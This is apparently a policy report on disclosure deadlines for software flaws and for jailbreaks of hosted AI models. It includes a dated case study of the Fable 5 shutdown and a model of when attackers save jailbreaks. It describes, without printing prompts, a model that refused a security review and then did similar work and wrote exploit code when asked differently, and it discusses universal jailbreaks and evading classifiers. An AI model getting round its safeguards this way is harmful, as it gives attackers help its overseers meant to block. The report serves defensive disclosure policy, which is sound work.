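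Her premise is mostly right, but it isn't enough to support the conclusion. The expected harm from a day without a fix is the chance that attackers have the flaw multiplied by the damage they can do with it. If attackers are equally likely to have two flaws, a maintainer should fix the more damaging one first. An overloaded maintainer can see that order from tiered deadlines but not from a uniform one. The uniform rule works for Project Zero largely because the team reports only flaws of substantial severity, whereas Anthropic's reports cover thousands of flaws of every severity.

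Whoever assigns a severity tier may have a reason to skew it. When Anthropic and a maintainer disagree, the company generally accepts the maintainer's rating, so a maintainer can get 15 more days by calling a high-severity flaw medium. If Anthropic has credible evidence that attackers are already using the flaw, the deadline is 7 days whatever the rating. Letting the finder decide would instead tempt the finder to rate flaws too high, since a higher rating makes a finding look more impressive. The gap between the tiers is only 15 days, which keeps either temptation small.

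Zorz notes that the new deadlines do not cover findings that no human has reviewed, such as those from Anthropic's OSS Scanner, and that the company has not said which deadline does. A larger doubt is whether Anthropic will enforce its deadlines. In November 2026 it acknowledged that it was still holding severe flaws that had passed the existing 90-day deadline, and gave their maintainers another 30 days. A severe flaw that it reported on 22 May and that nobody had fixed would stay private for more than 200 days. The extension may have been kind to the maintainers and possibly safer for users, but it gives the next maintainer who receives a 30-day deadline some reason to doubt that it will be enforced.

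### Settling the date with the vendor

OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) sets no deadline for disclosing flaws that the company finds in other people's software. OpenAI usually publishes only once the vendor or maintainer explicitly agrees. It may publish without consent in some cases, including when there is credible evidence of active attacks, when the vendor cannot be reached or has not acted with appropriate diligence, and when OpenAI needs to protect itself, its users or the public. It may also tell government bodies or national response teams instead of the public.

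Without a fixed deadline, OpenAI doesn't have to publish a dangerous flaw while a careful vendor is still testing the fix. But OpenAI decides what counts as appropriate diligence, and a vendor can't know in advance how long OpenAI will wait. Project Zero gave up on vendor-chosen dates because fixes came too slowly. OpenAI's policy dates from September 2025, before most of the 2026 cuts, and the company expects to change it substantially as AI automates more of the work.

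The Zero Day Initiative (ZDI), a programme that pays researchers for flaws, combines a long fixed deadline with some discretion. Its *Disclosure Policy* gives vendors 120 days, with rare extensions. If a vendor misses the deadline without a reasonable explanation, ZDI publishes a limited advisory that includes ways for users to protect themselves. It also plans to publish a summary of its correspondence with the vendor, which gives the vendor a reason to answer politely and on time. If a vendor never answers, ZDI may publish 15 business days after first trying to contact it.

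ZDI varies its deadline by severity only when a vendor's earlier patch was faulty. The vendor then has 30 days if the flaw is critical and attacks are happening or imminent, 60 days if the flaw is serious but the first patch gives some protection, and 90 days otherwise. Shorter deadlines make sense here because the faulty patch has already shown attackers where to look.

The *Responsible disclosure policy* of HiddenLayer, an AI security firm, sets a deadline of 60 days, with 30 more in special circumstances, such as when a vendor in regular contact is about to release a patch. The 60 days start when HiddenLayer discovers the flaw or receives a written report of it, so any delay in telling the vendor leaves the vendor less time. Vendors that do not acknowledge the report within 15 days get 45 days in total. Anyone who finds a flaw in HiddenLayer's own products must give the company at least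 90 days' notice before telling others.

Mindgard's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* is the only one of these policies written with the repair of AI models in mind. Under the policy, a fix may be a filter on inputs or outputs, a stronger set of built-in instructions or a change in how the system retrieves data. Mindgard judges the fix by how well it holds up, and may not regard the flaw as fixed if a slight rewording of the prompt gets around it. Some flaws go away only when the developer retrains the model, which takes time and a lot of computing power. Mindgard will consider this when a developer asks for an extension, provided the developer protects users with interim measures such as filters while it retrains.

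That condition is worth copying because it makes the developer do something at once that the finder can test. Without it, a developer could justify almost any delay by saying it is retraining the model, which an outsider has no way to check. The rest of Mindgard's policy is harder to copy because it gives two deadlines. One passage sets a limit of 90 days, but the detailed timeline has Mindgard publishing 30 days after the report. Extensions are generally up to 30 days each and can be renewed as long as the developer keeps making progress, so the total delay has no fixed limit.

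### Two weeks, or no embargo at all

Companies and volunteers who package Linux and similar operating systems use two private mailing lists to prepare updates for a security flaw shortly before it becomes public. Openwall's *Operating system distribution security contact lists* limits embargoes to 14 days, with fewer than 7 preferred, and requires reporters to propose a publication date in their first message. On that date, the reporter must publish enough for outsiders to fix the flaw too, but may hold back attack code for another 1 to 30 days, roughly as long as others would need to write their own.

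Embargoes on these lists are short in practice. Openwall recorded 139 reports between January and October 2026, with a median embargo of 6.7 days and a mean of 8.6. Some ran far past the limit, but those figures can mislead. The longest lasted nearly 58 days. It began with a request for a 90-day embargo, and the list eventually published the report under a heading calling it "AI slop". Another embargo, for a flaw in a text-editing tool, counts as 32 days although the flaw was public elsewhere after 11.

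Such a short limit works because the lists are mostly for people who already have a fix and need a few days to package it. It works less well when no fix exists yet. Solar Designer, who runs the lists, accepted in *linux-distros list policy and Linux kernel, again* (2023) that 14 days might not be enough, especially for flaws in the design of processors, and said it was luck that almost nobody had brought him one. When he had earlier proposed cutting the standard maximum to 7 days, Marc objected in *distros & linux-distros embargo period and message format* that distributors also needed time for testing, and that a shorter maximum would only make everyone miss the date. The maximum is still 14 days, although the typical embargo in 2026 was about as short as Solar Designer had wanted.

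Anthropic shortens the period of silence for more severe flaws, while the Linux community lengthens it. Openwall wants reports of low-severity flaws to go straight to its public list. The Linux kernel's developers will hold back a finished fix for up to 7 days, and for up to 14 only if the bug is critical enough to need it, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs*. These policies conflict less than they appear to, because they mostly cover different phases. Anthropic's 30 and 45 days limit the wait for a fix, while the Linux periods mostly cover the days between a fix and its release to users. The formula for embargo length is consistent with this.

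In 2026 some maintainers began to ask whether AI-found flaws should have an embargo at all. Stanley (2026), who coordinates security reports for several large open-source projects, raised the question on the public security list in April, in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*. Stanley was tempted to assume that anyone else could easily find whatever a language model had found, and to stop handling such reports in secret. Bachmeyer (2026) agreed in the same thread, arguing that a model that finds a bug for a well-meaning researcher will find it for a criminal too. Lang (2026), who works on cryptography at Red Hat, added that independent groups using language models were reporting the same flaws to Red Hat while the embargoes were still running.

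In a later message, Stanley gave reasons mostly unrelated to attackers. The projects already limited embargoes to 90 days, but the volunteers coordinating reports could not keep up, and handling everything privately was causing accidents that broke embargoes early. Developers under pressure were also pasting embargoed reports into public AI services to get help with fixes. Making a report public would at least let more people help.

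Colleagues gave Stanley three arguments for keeping embargoes. First, some business contracts with AI companies promise that one customer's data will not reach another. Second, new data takes around six months to get into a public model, which is longer than the embargo. Third, searching with these models is slow and expensive, so calling a flaw public because a model can find it is close to saying that any flaw is public to someone with enough time and money. The first two arguments address the worry that the AI service will leak the flaw, but not the risk that a stranger will independently run the same search. Bachmeyer considered that the bigger risk, and Lang had seen it happen. Only the third argument addresses it, and how strong that argument is depends on the flaw. Stanley ended up in the middle, telling colleagues to avoid embargoes unless necessary.

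Linus Torvalds, who leads the Linux kernel project, went further in May by proposing that any security bug found by AI count as public. Tarreau (2026, *Documentation*), who was drafting the new rules, said this would help the kernel's security team a great deal. Tom's Hardware reports that Torvalds also complained that nobody on a private list could see what others had already sent in, so maintainers spent their time sorting duplicates and pointing people to fixes that were weeks old. The kernel documentation now tells reporters to treat any bug they found with AI help as public, because several people tend to report such bugs, often on the same day. It also tells them to keep the reproducer, the code that triggers the bug, private and give it to maintainers on request.

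The best objection in the kernel thread came from Peisach (2026), who argued that a bug anyone could find with AI is still hard to find until somebody publishes it, and that an announcement shows everyone where to look. ROI AI (2026), a company that searches for bugs, made a similar point on the security list. It said that one of its most effective methods is to have models look for engineers who describe vulnerabilities in public. Attackers can presumably do the same. ROI AI also argued that public reports put maintainers under time pressure, while private ones would let them work at their own pace.

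In the formula's terms, Torvalds claims that a0, the attack rate before publication, is already close to a1, the rate afterwards. Duplicate reports are evidence that a0 has risen, but they come from people who report bugs and don't show how many attackers are running the same searches or acting on the results. The kernel's rule makes more sense as a response to workload. If private handling slows the fix, publishing everything except the reproducer may shorten the time users are exposed, even if it tips off a few attackers.

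The written rule also covers more than Torvalds's argument supports. He was talking about bugs that turn up with more or less standard AI tools, without exceptional resources. The kernel documentation makes no exception for a flaw that took a restricted model and a long, expensive search to find, even though others may not know about it. To check whether others could easily find the flaw, the finder can use the same widely available models used to check capability gain. If those models find it in most runs without hints, the embargo protects very little.

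Other projects have settled between the kernel's position and the older deadlines. Coopersmith (2026), who works on Oracle's Solaris operating system, listed three internet name server projects, BIND, Unbound and PowerDNS, as leaning toward the kernel's position. CPANSec (2026), which handles security reports for Perl's public code library, cut its default embargo from 28 days to 14. It reasoned that users need to know about flaws that attackers may already have, but that immediate publication would be unfair to people who maintain code in their spare time. The 14 days are a recommendation. Maintainers can ask for longer, and CPANSec itself suggests more time when the problem is complicated.

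### Whether deadlines speed up repairs

All the deadlines are based on the belief that vendors work faster when publication is coming. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, tested part of this with records from CERT/CC and the security website SecurityFocus. They found that public disclosure of a flaw made the vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release the patch at any given moment. Vendors also moved faster on more severe flaws and more slowly on flaws that CERT/CC had not disclosed. Open-source vendors were quicker than closed-source ones.

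Suppose a vendor has a 1% chance of releasing the patch on any given day, and publication raises that chance by a factor of 2.5, to 2.5%. The median time to a patch would fall from about 69 days to about 27. Counting only the harm done before the patch comes out, publishing an unfixed flaw reduces harm if it multiplies the daily harm by less than 2.5, in other words, if attackers were already striking at more than 40% of the rate they would reach after publication. Publishing a flaw that attackers don't yet know about increases the harm.

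The study was observational, so some of the effect may come from finders publishing sooner when they expected a patch soon. The data are also old, from a time when maintainers did not have dozens of AI-generated reports waiting.

Project Zero's record shows how vendors respond to the threat of publication. By July 2025 the team had 2,131 flaws with a 90-day deadline in its tracker and had published 95 of them without a patch. Vendors therefore fixed 95.5% in time, but that figure includes fixes made during a grace period. From February 2015 vendors could get 14 extra days if they committed to a fix within that time. Of the 1,927 flaws since then, vendors fixed 1,629 within 90 days and another 238 in the grace period, and did not fix the other 60 in time.

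Before the two-week grace period was introduced, vendors failed to fix 35 of 204 flaws (about 17%) within 90 days. Afterwards, they failed to do so for 298 of 1,927 (about 15%). Vendors barely improved against the 90-day limit, and most of the apparent gain came from the extra two weeks. Some vendors surely used the extra time because it was available and would have finished sooner without it. Full X will test this, since it removes the grace period and then shortens the deadline.

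The record has no comparison group, so we can't tell from it how many of these flaws vendors would have fixed in 90 days anyway. The team's own examples are more suggestive. One vendor's response time on the same product improved by 40% over seven years, and another doubled how often it released security updates. Zero Day Initiative says that vendors fixed flaws faster after it cut its deadline from 180 days to 120. These organisations are defending their own rules and chose which successes to mention, but their claims are consistent with the 2010 study.

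Kenna Security and the Cyentia Institute found a less favourable result when they studied 473 flaws that attackers had exploited. Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development* reports that releasing attack code before a patch existed gave criminals a head start and did not make companies hurry to fix the problem. The study looked mainly at the security of corporate networks, so it is better evidence of how quickly customers install fixes than of how quickly vendors write them. Because it covered only exploited flaws, it also leaves out every case in which early publication did no harm. Even so, it is a good reason to leave out working attack code when a deadline passes without a fix, since the pressure on the vendor comes from the public knowing about the flaw.

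### Extensions and exceptions

The table gives each organisation's normal period and the extra time it allows.

| Organisation | Normal period | Extra time |
|---|---|---|
| Project Zero | 90 days, falling to 60 and then 30 | Rare exceptions |
| Anthropic, from 2027 | 30 days (high and critical), 45 days (others) | 14 days if the maintainer is making progress |
| Zero Day Initiative | 120 days | Rare |
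| HiddenLayer | 60 days | 30 days |
| Mindgard | 30 or 90 days | Up to 30 days, renewable |
| CPANSec | 14 days | On request |
| Openwall's private lists | 14 days at most | None |
| OpenAI | None set | Not applicable |

Project Zero, Anthropic and some others shorten the period to 7 days when attackers are already using the flaw. Anthropic allows 7 more days if the maintainer is working on a fix and asks for them.

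Project Zero grants an exception only if publishing would probably cause harm to users on a very wide scale and waiting would help prevent it, so severity alone isn't enough. The team has made five exceptions in 12 years, covering ten flaws, and lists them publicly. The best known is for Spectre and Meltdown, two processor design flaws that let one program read another's secrets. Chip makers and operating-system companies had to prepare fixes together, and the details stayed private for 216 days. Another exception covered four flaws in the modems of phones with Samsung's Exynos chips, which attackers could reach over the internet. Details of those flaws stayed private for 136 to 174 days.

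Two of the five exceptions were for flaws that attackers were already using, which normally have a 7-day limit. In one, from October 2020, three flaws stayed private for about 100 days. So even the strictest published rule is sometimes relaxed, most of all for flaws that are hardest to fix and put the most people at risk. The exceptions covered ten flaws out of more than 2,100, few enough that vendors still expect the deadline to hold. Silvanovich says exceptions will continue for hardware, but she also wants vendors to prepare ways to protect users without a patch.

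The less an organisation publishes about its extensions, the more its deadline depends on trust. Anthropic publicly announced its 30 extra days for overdue flaws, and they apply to all the maintainers concerned, which is better than a private arrangement. Mindgard's renewable extensions could in principle go on for years without anyone outside noticing. ZDI's plan to publish its correspondence with vendors is a safeguard that any finder can easily adopt, since keeping a dated log takes a few minutes.

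### What a single finder can take from this

When Project Zero publishes an unfixed flaw, the product's users bear the risk, but other vendors see that the team enforces its deadlines and fix later flaws on time. Someone who will only ever report one flaw doesn't get that later benefit. For that person, carrying out the threat to publish has mostly downsides, and the vendor may guess this.

A finder whose threat to publish may not be believed has two options. One is to report through a coordinator such as CERT/CC, which has a reputation to protect and a policy of publishing after 45 days. The other is to promise that, if the deadline passes without a fix, the finder will publish only a limited advisory of the kind ZDI issues, which gives the product, the severity and ways to reduce the risk but not the method of attack. A vendor has more reason to believe this threat because the finder could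 carry it out with a clear conscience.

No study compares the four rules directly, so choosing among them takes judgement. For a flaw that a vendor can fix, a reasonable default for an individual is to set a fixed date in the first message and allow one extension if the vendor shows evidence of progress, such as a patch to test or a working temporary protection. A deadline of 30 to 45 days fits a company with a security team. A volunteer project with a long queue may need longer, and a finder with several reports for the same project should agree on an order with the maintainers before setting any deadlines. A purely negotiated date suits a vendor that has fixed things promptly before. Publishing at once makes sense only when the finder has good evidence that others already know about the flaw, or when the people who have to fix it ask for immediate publication, as happens with the Linux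 kernel.

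## Setting the clock for a jailbreak of a hosted model

A hosted model runs on the developer's own servers, so users don't have to install anything when the developer fixes a jailbreak, and the exposure half-life shrinks to hours once the new safeguard is running. The finder still has to estimate how long the developer needs to build that safeguard and how much of the problem it will remove. Developers publish very little about either.

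### What a developer does to fix one

Most fixes involve classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that scan conversations and block requests or answers that look dangerous. When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, Anthropic sends it to an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. The developer can adjust a classifier, train a new one, suspend the accounts of people using the jailbreak, retrain the model or withdraw it. In the table, the two times for Fable 5 come from Anthropic's dated accounts and from news reports of when the model went offline. The other times are rough estimates.

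| Repair | Time | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraw the model | Under 5 hours for Fable 5 | Everyone loses access |
| Suspend accounts | Hours, once the developer has identified them | Attackers can open new accounts |
| Retune an existing classifier | Hours to days | Blocks more harmless requests |
| Train a new classifier | At most 18 days for Fable 5 | May miss attacks unlike its training examples |
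| Retrain the model | Weeks or months | Expensive, and may change other behaviour |

The 18 days run from the US export order of 12 June to the announcement of the new classifier on 30 June. They include negotiations and government testing, so the engineering may have taken much less time.

To suspend accounts, a developer needs records of who has used the jailbreak. Anthropic requires 30-day retention of customer data for Fable 5, partly so that it can study jailbreaks. If a developer waits a month to search such records, it may lose the earliest evidence that someone else knew the jailbreak. A finder should therefore ask for the search in their first message to the developer.

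Developers and outside testers disagree about how quickly jailbreaks can be fixed. Google has argued that fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines, and gives this as a reason for not running a disclosure programme for them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Both can be right, because blocking one class takes much less work than making a model hard to jailbreak in general. An embargo on a single finding only needs to last long enough for the developer to block that class.

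### Blocked examples and working variants

Anthropic reports that its new classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases, and that the answers that get through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. That figure covers one known technique. If 1% of attempts got through and each attempt were independent, an attacker would need about 69 tries for a 50% chance of at least one success. That many blocked requests should draw attention to the account, so the classifier and account suspensions work better together.

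The 99% figure doesn't show how the classifier handles a reworded version. CNAS explains that a classifier learns an approximate boundary between acceptable and dangerous requests from examples. More examples make the boundary more accurate, but the classifier will always mistake some dangerous requests for acceptable ones. Research by either Barton-Cooper or Gleave found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple public techniques. When there are that many, blocking one may make little difference to an attacker.

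A broader block interferes with more legitimate work. Anthropic's new classifier flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often than the old one did. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and helped write the international standards on vulnerability disclosure, thinks even the narrower fix was a mistake. In *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she argues that the behaviour Amazon reported cannot meaningfully be fixed, because a model that stops doing it also becomes worse at repairing software. A developer that takes this view of a finding will never produce a fix, so an embargo set to last until the fix is released would have no end date.

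There is little evidence on whether published jailbreaks still work months later. iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that in July a researcher and colleagues from the institute that houses CERT/CC described several ways around the safeguards of Anthropic's chatbots. In December the researcher said that jailbreaking still worked and that Anthropic was not answering emails. This is one person's account, and Anthropic may have judged the findings too minor to act on.

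The jailbreak collector 0DIN advertises "hundreds of days" of early access to its reports. This is a weaker hint that jailbreaks last, because customers would have little reason to pay for such early access if most of the jailbreaks stopped working within a week. Anyone with access to the models could measure persistence by rerunning a fixed set of published jailbreaks every month and counting how many still work.

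### Fable 5, from launch to return

The best-documented repair of a hosted model took place in public and under government pressure. The dates come mainly from Anthropic and two news reconstructions, Herrera and Nolan's *The week that changed AI* (2026) and Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Times are US Eastern.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and its less restricted twin, Mythos 5, to selected partners |
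| By 11 June | Amazon researchers find a way past Fable 5's safeguards, and Amazon tells Anthropic |
| 11 June | Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, tells US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent |
| 12 June, 1 p.m. | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a source at the company |
| 12 June, 5:21 p.m. | The Commerce Department's export directive reaches Anthropic |
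| 12 June, about 10 p.m. | Anthropic suspends both models for all users |
| 14 June | Senior Anthropic technical staff are in Washington for talks |
| 26 June | The government approves Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls, and Anthropic announces the new classifier |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns |

The directive barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using the models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone.

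Amazon's report to the developer stayed private for at most two days. Jassy raised the finding on an unrelated call with White House officials, and they encouraged him to take it to Bessent. At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning. By Monday 15 June Moussouris had described the method publicly, two weeks before Anthropic announced its fix. The early publication probably did no harm, because Fable 5 was offline and other models would do the same work without any bypass.

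### Three accounts of how bad it was

The government treated the finding as a national security threat. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said that a trusted partner had broken the guardrails separating Fable 5 from the unrestricted model, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. An official told Axios that other companies' models did not pose the same threat because they had not reached Mythos's level. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a report by the news site Semafor that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group of already using the jailbreak. Semafor could not establish what evidence officials had, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access with it.

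In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued on the day of the order, Anthropic called the finding narrow and described the flaws the model had found as minor and already known. It also complained that the government had given it only verbal evidence. Anthropic's later tests on weaker models, covered in the section on severity, supported its view.

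Moussouris read Amazon's paper at Anthropic's request and went further, saying there had been no bypass. According to her, the researchers used open-source code with known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but then carried out an ordinary defensive request. The researchers took several manual steps to turn the results into scripts for testing patches.

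Dozens of security specialists signed an open letter against the order. They argued that other commercial and open models could reproduce the results, according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat*. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz concluded in *The Once And Future Fable #3* that there had been no jailbreak, but still thought Anthropic should have taken the model down.

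The evidence about uplift favours Anthropic, and what the safeguard let through was worth almost nothing to an attacker. But the safeguard did fail, so the critics' claim that nothing went wrong is too strong. Fable 5 refused a request and then did much the same work when the researchers asked differently. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw, and Anthropic lists exploit development among the activities it expects to block.

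### What a rating and a clock would have changed

Under Anthropic's draft severity scale, a finding with no capability gain gets the lowest rating, CJS-0, and needs no embargo. Before issuing its statement on 12 June, Anthropic checked the reported capabilities against other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5. If officials had agreed in advance to accept such a comparison from a tester they trusted, they could have learned in about a day whether there was any gain.

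Officials reportedly asked Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or remove the model, but the 90-minute deadline left removal as the only option, because a developer can't train and test a classifier in that time. A schedule with an intermediate step could have required Anthropic to widen its safety margin within a day or two, by sending more security requests to the weaker model, while both sides studied the report. According to a source familiar with the government's thinking, the order would never have come if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

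An agreed rating would not have removed the mistrust, though. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. The administration and Anthropic were also fighting in court over the military's use of Anthropic's models. Officials might have disputed the test, or argued that Amazon's narrow result showed where a broader one could be found.

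The government's treatment of another model soon afterwards suggests that severity was not the deciding factor. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 9 July, after the White House cleared it. According to the system card published that day, the UK AI Security Institute had found universal jailbreaks for hacking tasks, often within hours, including some that kept working throughout long tasks the model carried out by itself. disclose.io, a project that promotes legal protection for security researchers, notes in *Policy Pulse* (2026) that this is arguably worse than what Amazon found. One important difference is that the institute had access before release, so OpenAI had a chance to respond before the public could use the model.

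### What finders agree to when they report

A finder's embargo often depends on which programme receives the report, since the terms differ greatly even within one company.

| Programme | Who can report | When the finder may publish |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's biological bounty | Accepted applicants who sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA) | No date given |
| Anthropic's bounty for weapons-related jailbreaks | Accepted applicants who sign an NDA | Only with Anthropic's express consent |
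| Anthropic's cyber jailbreak programme for Fable 5 | Anyone, without an NDA | Once the finder and Anthropic have coordinated the timing |
| Google DeepMind, Meta, SpaceXAI | Jailbreaks are out of scope | No terms |
| 0DIN | Researchers who submit under its terms | 0DIN publishes some reports and withholds most |

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* initially ran for a fixed testing period. It offered $25,000 for a single prompt that got the model to answer all five of its biological safety questions, and the NDA covered every prompt, answer, finding and message. On 9 July OpenAI (2026) made the bounty a permanent private programme and doubled the reward to $50,000. Participants still sign an NDA.

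Anthropic's cyber programme pays nothing but gives finders much more freedom, including to report the same jailbreak to other affected developers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave doubt that the difference between Anthropic's two programmes reflects the size of the risk, and attribute it to outside pressure, since Anthropic set up the cyber programme after the Fable 5 shutdown. But some difference in the terms makes sense, because a weapons recipe stays dangerous after the jailbreak is fixed. That danger justifies keeping the recipe secret, but Anthropic could do so and still let finders mention that a fixed jailbreak once existed.

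Neither programme fixes a date. "Once timing is coordinated" means the finder must wait for Anthropic's agreement, so a company that stops answering email can delay publication indefinitely. When Anthropic finds flaws in other people's software, it gives maintainers 30 or 45 days and then publishes. Volunteers who have to get a patch to millions of machines therefore face a firmer deadline than a company that can update its own servers.

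Where jailbreaks are out of scope, finders have to use whatever other channel is available. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried Google's in-product options, a thumbs-down button and a form for reporting illegal content. These let them report a single bad answer but not describe a jailbreak method, and neither guaranteed a reply.

0DIN's *Public Disclosures* listed 92 public reports and 767 hidden ones, about 89% of the total. Paying customers can read the hidden reports, which 0DIN describes as the same ones vendors use to patch their systems. A company that has built a product on an affected model could use them to add its own protection. But 0DIN earns more from a report the longer it stays hidden, whether or not the developer has finished the repair, and every new customer could leak it. The safety of the arrangement depends on how carefully 0DIN checks its buyers.

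### Whether silence should have an end date

The best reason for indefinite silence is that a fix rarely covers every variant. Publishing the method shows attackers which part of the safeguards failed, so they can look for similar weaknesses. The same method may also work on a model whose developer has weaker safeguards or doesn't know about it. Programmes can also argue that participants chose to sign and that OpenAI pays its participants well.

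These are good reasons to withhold prompts and harmful answers, but much weaker reasons to hide that a jailbreak existed, how severe it was and how many days the developer took to block it. Attackers already assume that every model has jailbreaks. A method may also work on other developers' models, which is a reason to tell those developers, but the current NDAs do not clearly allow it. And the people an attacker might harm, unlike the finder, did not consent to the contract.

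An embargo with an end date gives the developer a reason to hurry and lets outsiders see whether it did. It also attracts people who find jailbreaks but would refuse a permanent NDA. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say many jailbreakers now publish on X instead, which gives the developer no warning. They add that security researchers used to accept embargoes of a few months and could still tell affected parties privately.

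Misuse of its own model already exposes a developer to lawsuits and bad publicity, so it could argue that it needs no deadline. But a company worried about bad publicity has a reason to keep the jailbreak secret permanently as well as a reason to fix it. The developer could also object that the evidence on deadlines comes from software vendors, which is true. Nobody seems to have tested whether a deadline speeds up a jailbreak fix.

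Setting a date for publishing a high-level account of the jailbreak, but no fixed date for the prompts, answers most of the objections on both sides. The public learns how the developer performed, and attackers learn almost nothing they can use. The main remaining drawback is that researchers can't study or reproduce a finding without its details.

### Jailbreaks that work on several developers' models

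A jailbreak often affects more than one company's models. All ten reports at the top of 0DIN's public list involve several models, although 0DIN's scoring rewards breadth and so probably attracts such findings. If the first developer to finish its repair publishes the method, the other companies' users are exposed. If everyone waits for the slowest, one unresponsive company can keep the finding secret indefinitely.

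The simplest solution is to tell every affected developer on the same day and give them all the same publication date. A developer that finishes early can announce the fix without describing the jailbreak method. On the agreed date, the finder publishes a high-level account and names the developers that have finished, which puts pressure on the slow ones without giving attackers anything to copy. If the jailbreak also works on an open-weight model, the finder may have to withhold the prompt permanently, because nobody can fix the copies people have already downloaded.

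An NDA signed with the first developer may forbid the finder from talking to the other companies, so the finder should test those companies' models before signing anything and ask for a written exception for reports to other developers. Someone who has already signed can ask the first developer to pass the finding on through the Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement, if the other companies belong to the Forum.

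### Attackers who wait for a better model

The length of an embargo depends partly on whether attackers already know the method, and the obvious sign is whether anyone else is using it. But a patient attacker might leave no such sign. *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* gives a simple model of the choice. Suppose a jailbreak has a 50% chance of surviving each period of h months, and the value of misusing the newest model grows by one unit every τ months, starting from one. The expected value of waiting Δ months is then

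V(Δ) = 2^(−Δ/h) × (1 + Δ/τ)

and the attacker does best by waiting h/ln 2 − τ months, or not at all if that is negative. The essay takes 4.3 months for τ, based on how quickly the length of tasks that AI models can complete has been doubling.

| Jailbreak half-life | Best wait | Gain over using it at once |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months or less | Almost none | Almost none |
| 6 months | 4.4 months | 22% |
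| 12 months | 13 months | 90% |

The result depends heavily on h, the persistence figure, which nobody has measured. At six months the gain is so small that an impatient attacker, or one afraid of rivals, would probably not wait. The formula also leaves out the idea in the essay's title, that using a jailbreak makes it easier to discover. An attacker who could use a method many times without being noticed would not have to choose between using it now and saving it for later.

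Even so, the model gives finders a reason to be cautious when a developer searches its logs and finds nobody else using the technique. If the technique is likely to work on the developer's next release too, this is weaker evidence that nobody else has it, because attackers may be saving it. The model also shows why repairs should carry over to new AI models. If developers reliably blocked old jailbreaks in each new release, h would fall and attackers would gain nothing by saving them.

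### A clock that could be defended

No developer has published a complete timeline for responding to jailbreaks. Anthropic comes closest. It promises to begin deploying preliminary protections as soon as it confirms that a jailbreak belongs to the most severe class, and it is creating a team to monitor its main reporting channels around the clock. It sets no deadline for confirming the severity, completing the repair, or publishing.

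The days in this table are a proposal, counted from the day the finder sends the report.

| Step | High or critical | Low or medium |
|---|---|---|
| Developer replies, runs the comparison with other models and gives a rating | Day 1 | Day 7 |
| First mitigation in place, and records searched for other users | Day 2 | Day 14 |
| Developer reports its tests of variants to the finder | Day 14 | Day 30 |
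| Finder publishes a high-level account | Day 21 | Day 45 |

The limits for severe findings are tight but realistic. Anthropic compared the reported capabilities with those of other models within about a day of learning of them, and announced a new classifier 18 days after the order. The 21-day limit allows slightly more time than that. The slower column ends at CERT/CC's 45 days, which a company that controls its own servers should be able to meet. A finding rated CJS-0 needs no clock, because attackers gain nothing from it.

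The first mitigation can be crude, such as a wider safety margin, a block on one kind of request or a switch to a weaker model for risky subjects, as long as the finder can check that the original example no longer works. If the developer has done this and needs longer for the full repair, the finder can reasonably allow one 14-day extension. A developer that never replies gets no extension.

The finder should use tests of variants to decide when, if ever, to publish the method itself. The formula from the section on patent terms applies here if the share of variants that still get through replaces the share of users still exposed. In that section's starting example, publication would do eight times as much harm per day as silence while everyone was exposed, so the finder should release the method only when fewer than one variant in eight works. If testers try about 23 variants and all are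 blocked, they can be 95% confident that the share is below that limit. For a finding ten times as severe, the limit is one in 80, and testers need about 240 variants, all blocked. These numbers are minimums because real attackers will choose variants more cleverly than testers who sample at random. A more severe finding therefore requires more testing before the method comes out, while the high-level account still appears sooner.

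The high-level account should name the developer and the model, the date of the report, the severity score on each axis, the kind of harm involved, and the dates when the first mitigation and the full repair took effect. It should omit the technique, the prompts and the model's harmful answers, and the finder should never publish those answers. If the developer has not fixed the jailbreak by the publication date, the account is still published, with a note that the jailbreak remains unfixed.

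The finder, or anyone the finder has trusted with the prompt, should try it again whenever the developer releases a new model. New models are sometimes vulnerable to very common jailbreaks, and if a release undoes the fix, the clock should restart from day one.

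## Findings that no patch can fix

When nobody can fix the problem, as with a weapon recipe or a weakness in a downloaded model, the embargo formula gives no end date until something else changes. The finder has to name in advance either a condition for publishing, such as an update to the software that screens DNA orders, or a date for reviewing the decision. The finder can also publish most of the finding and withhold one part permanently.

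### Weaknesses in open-weight models

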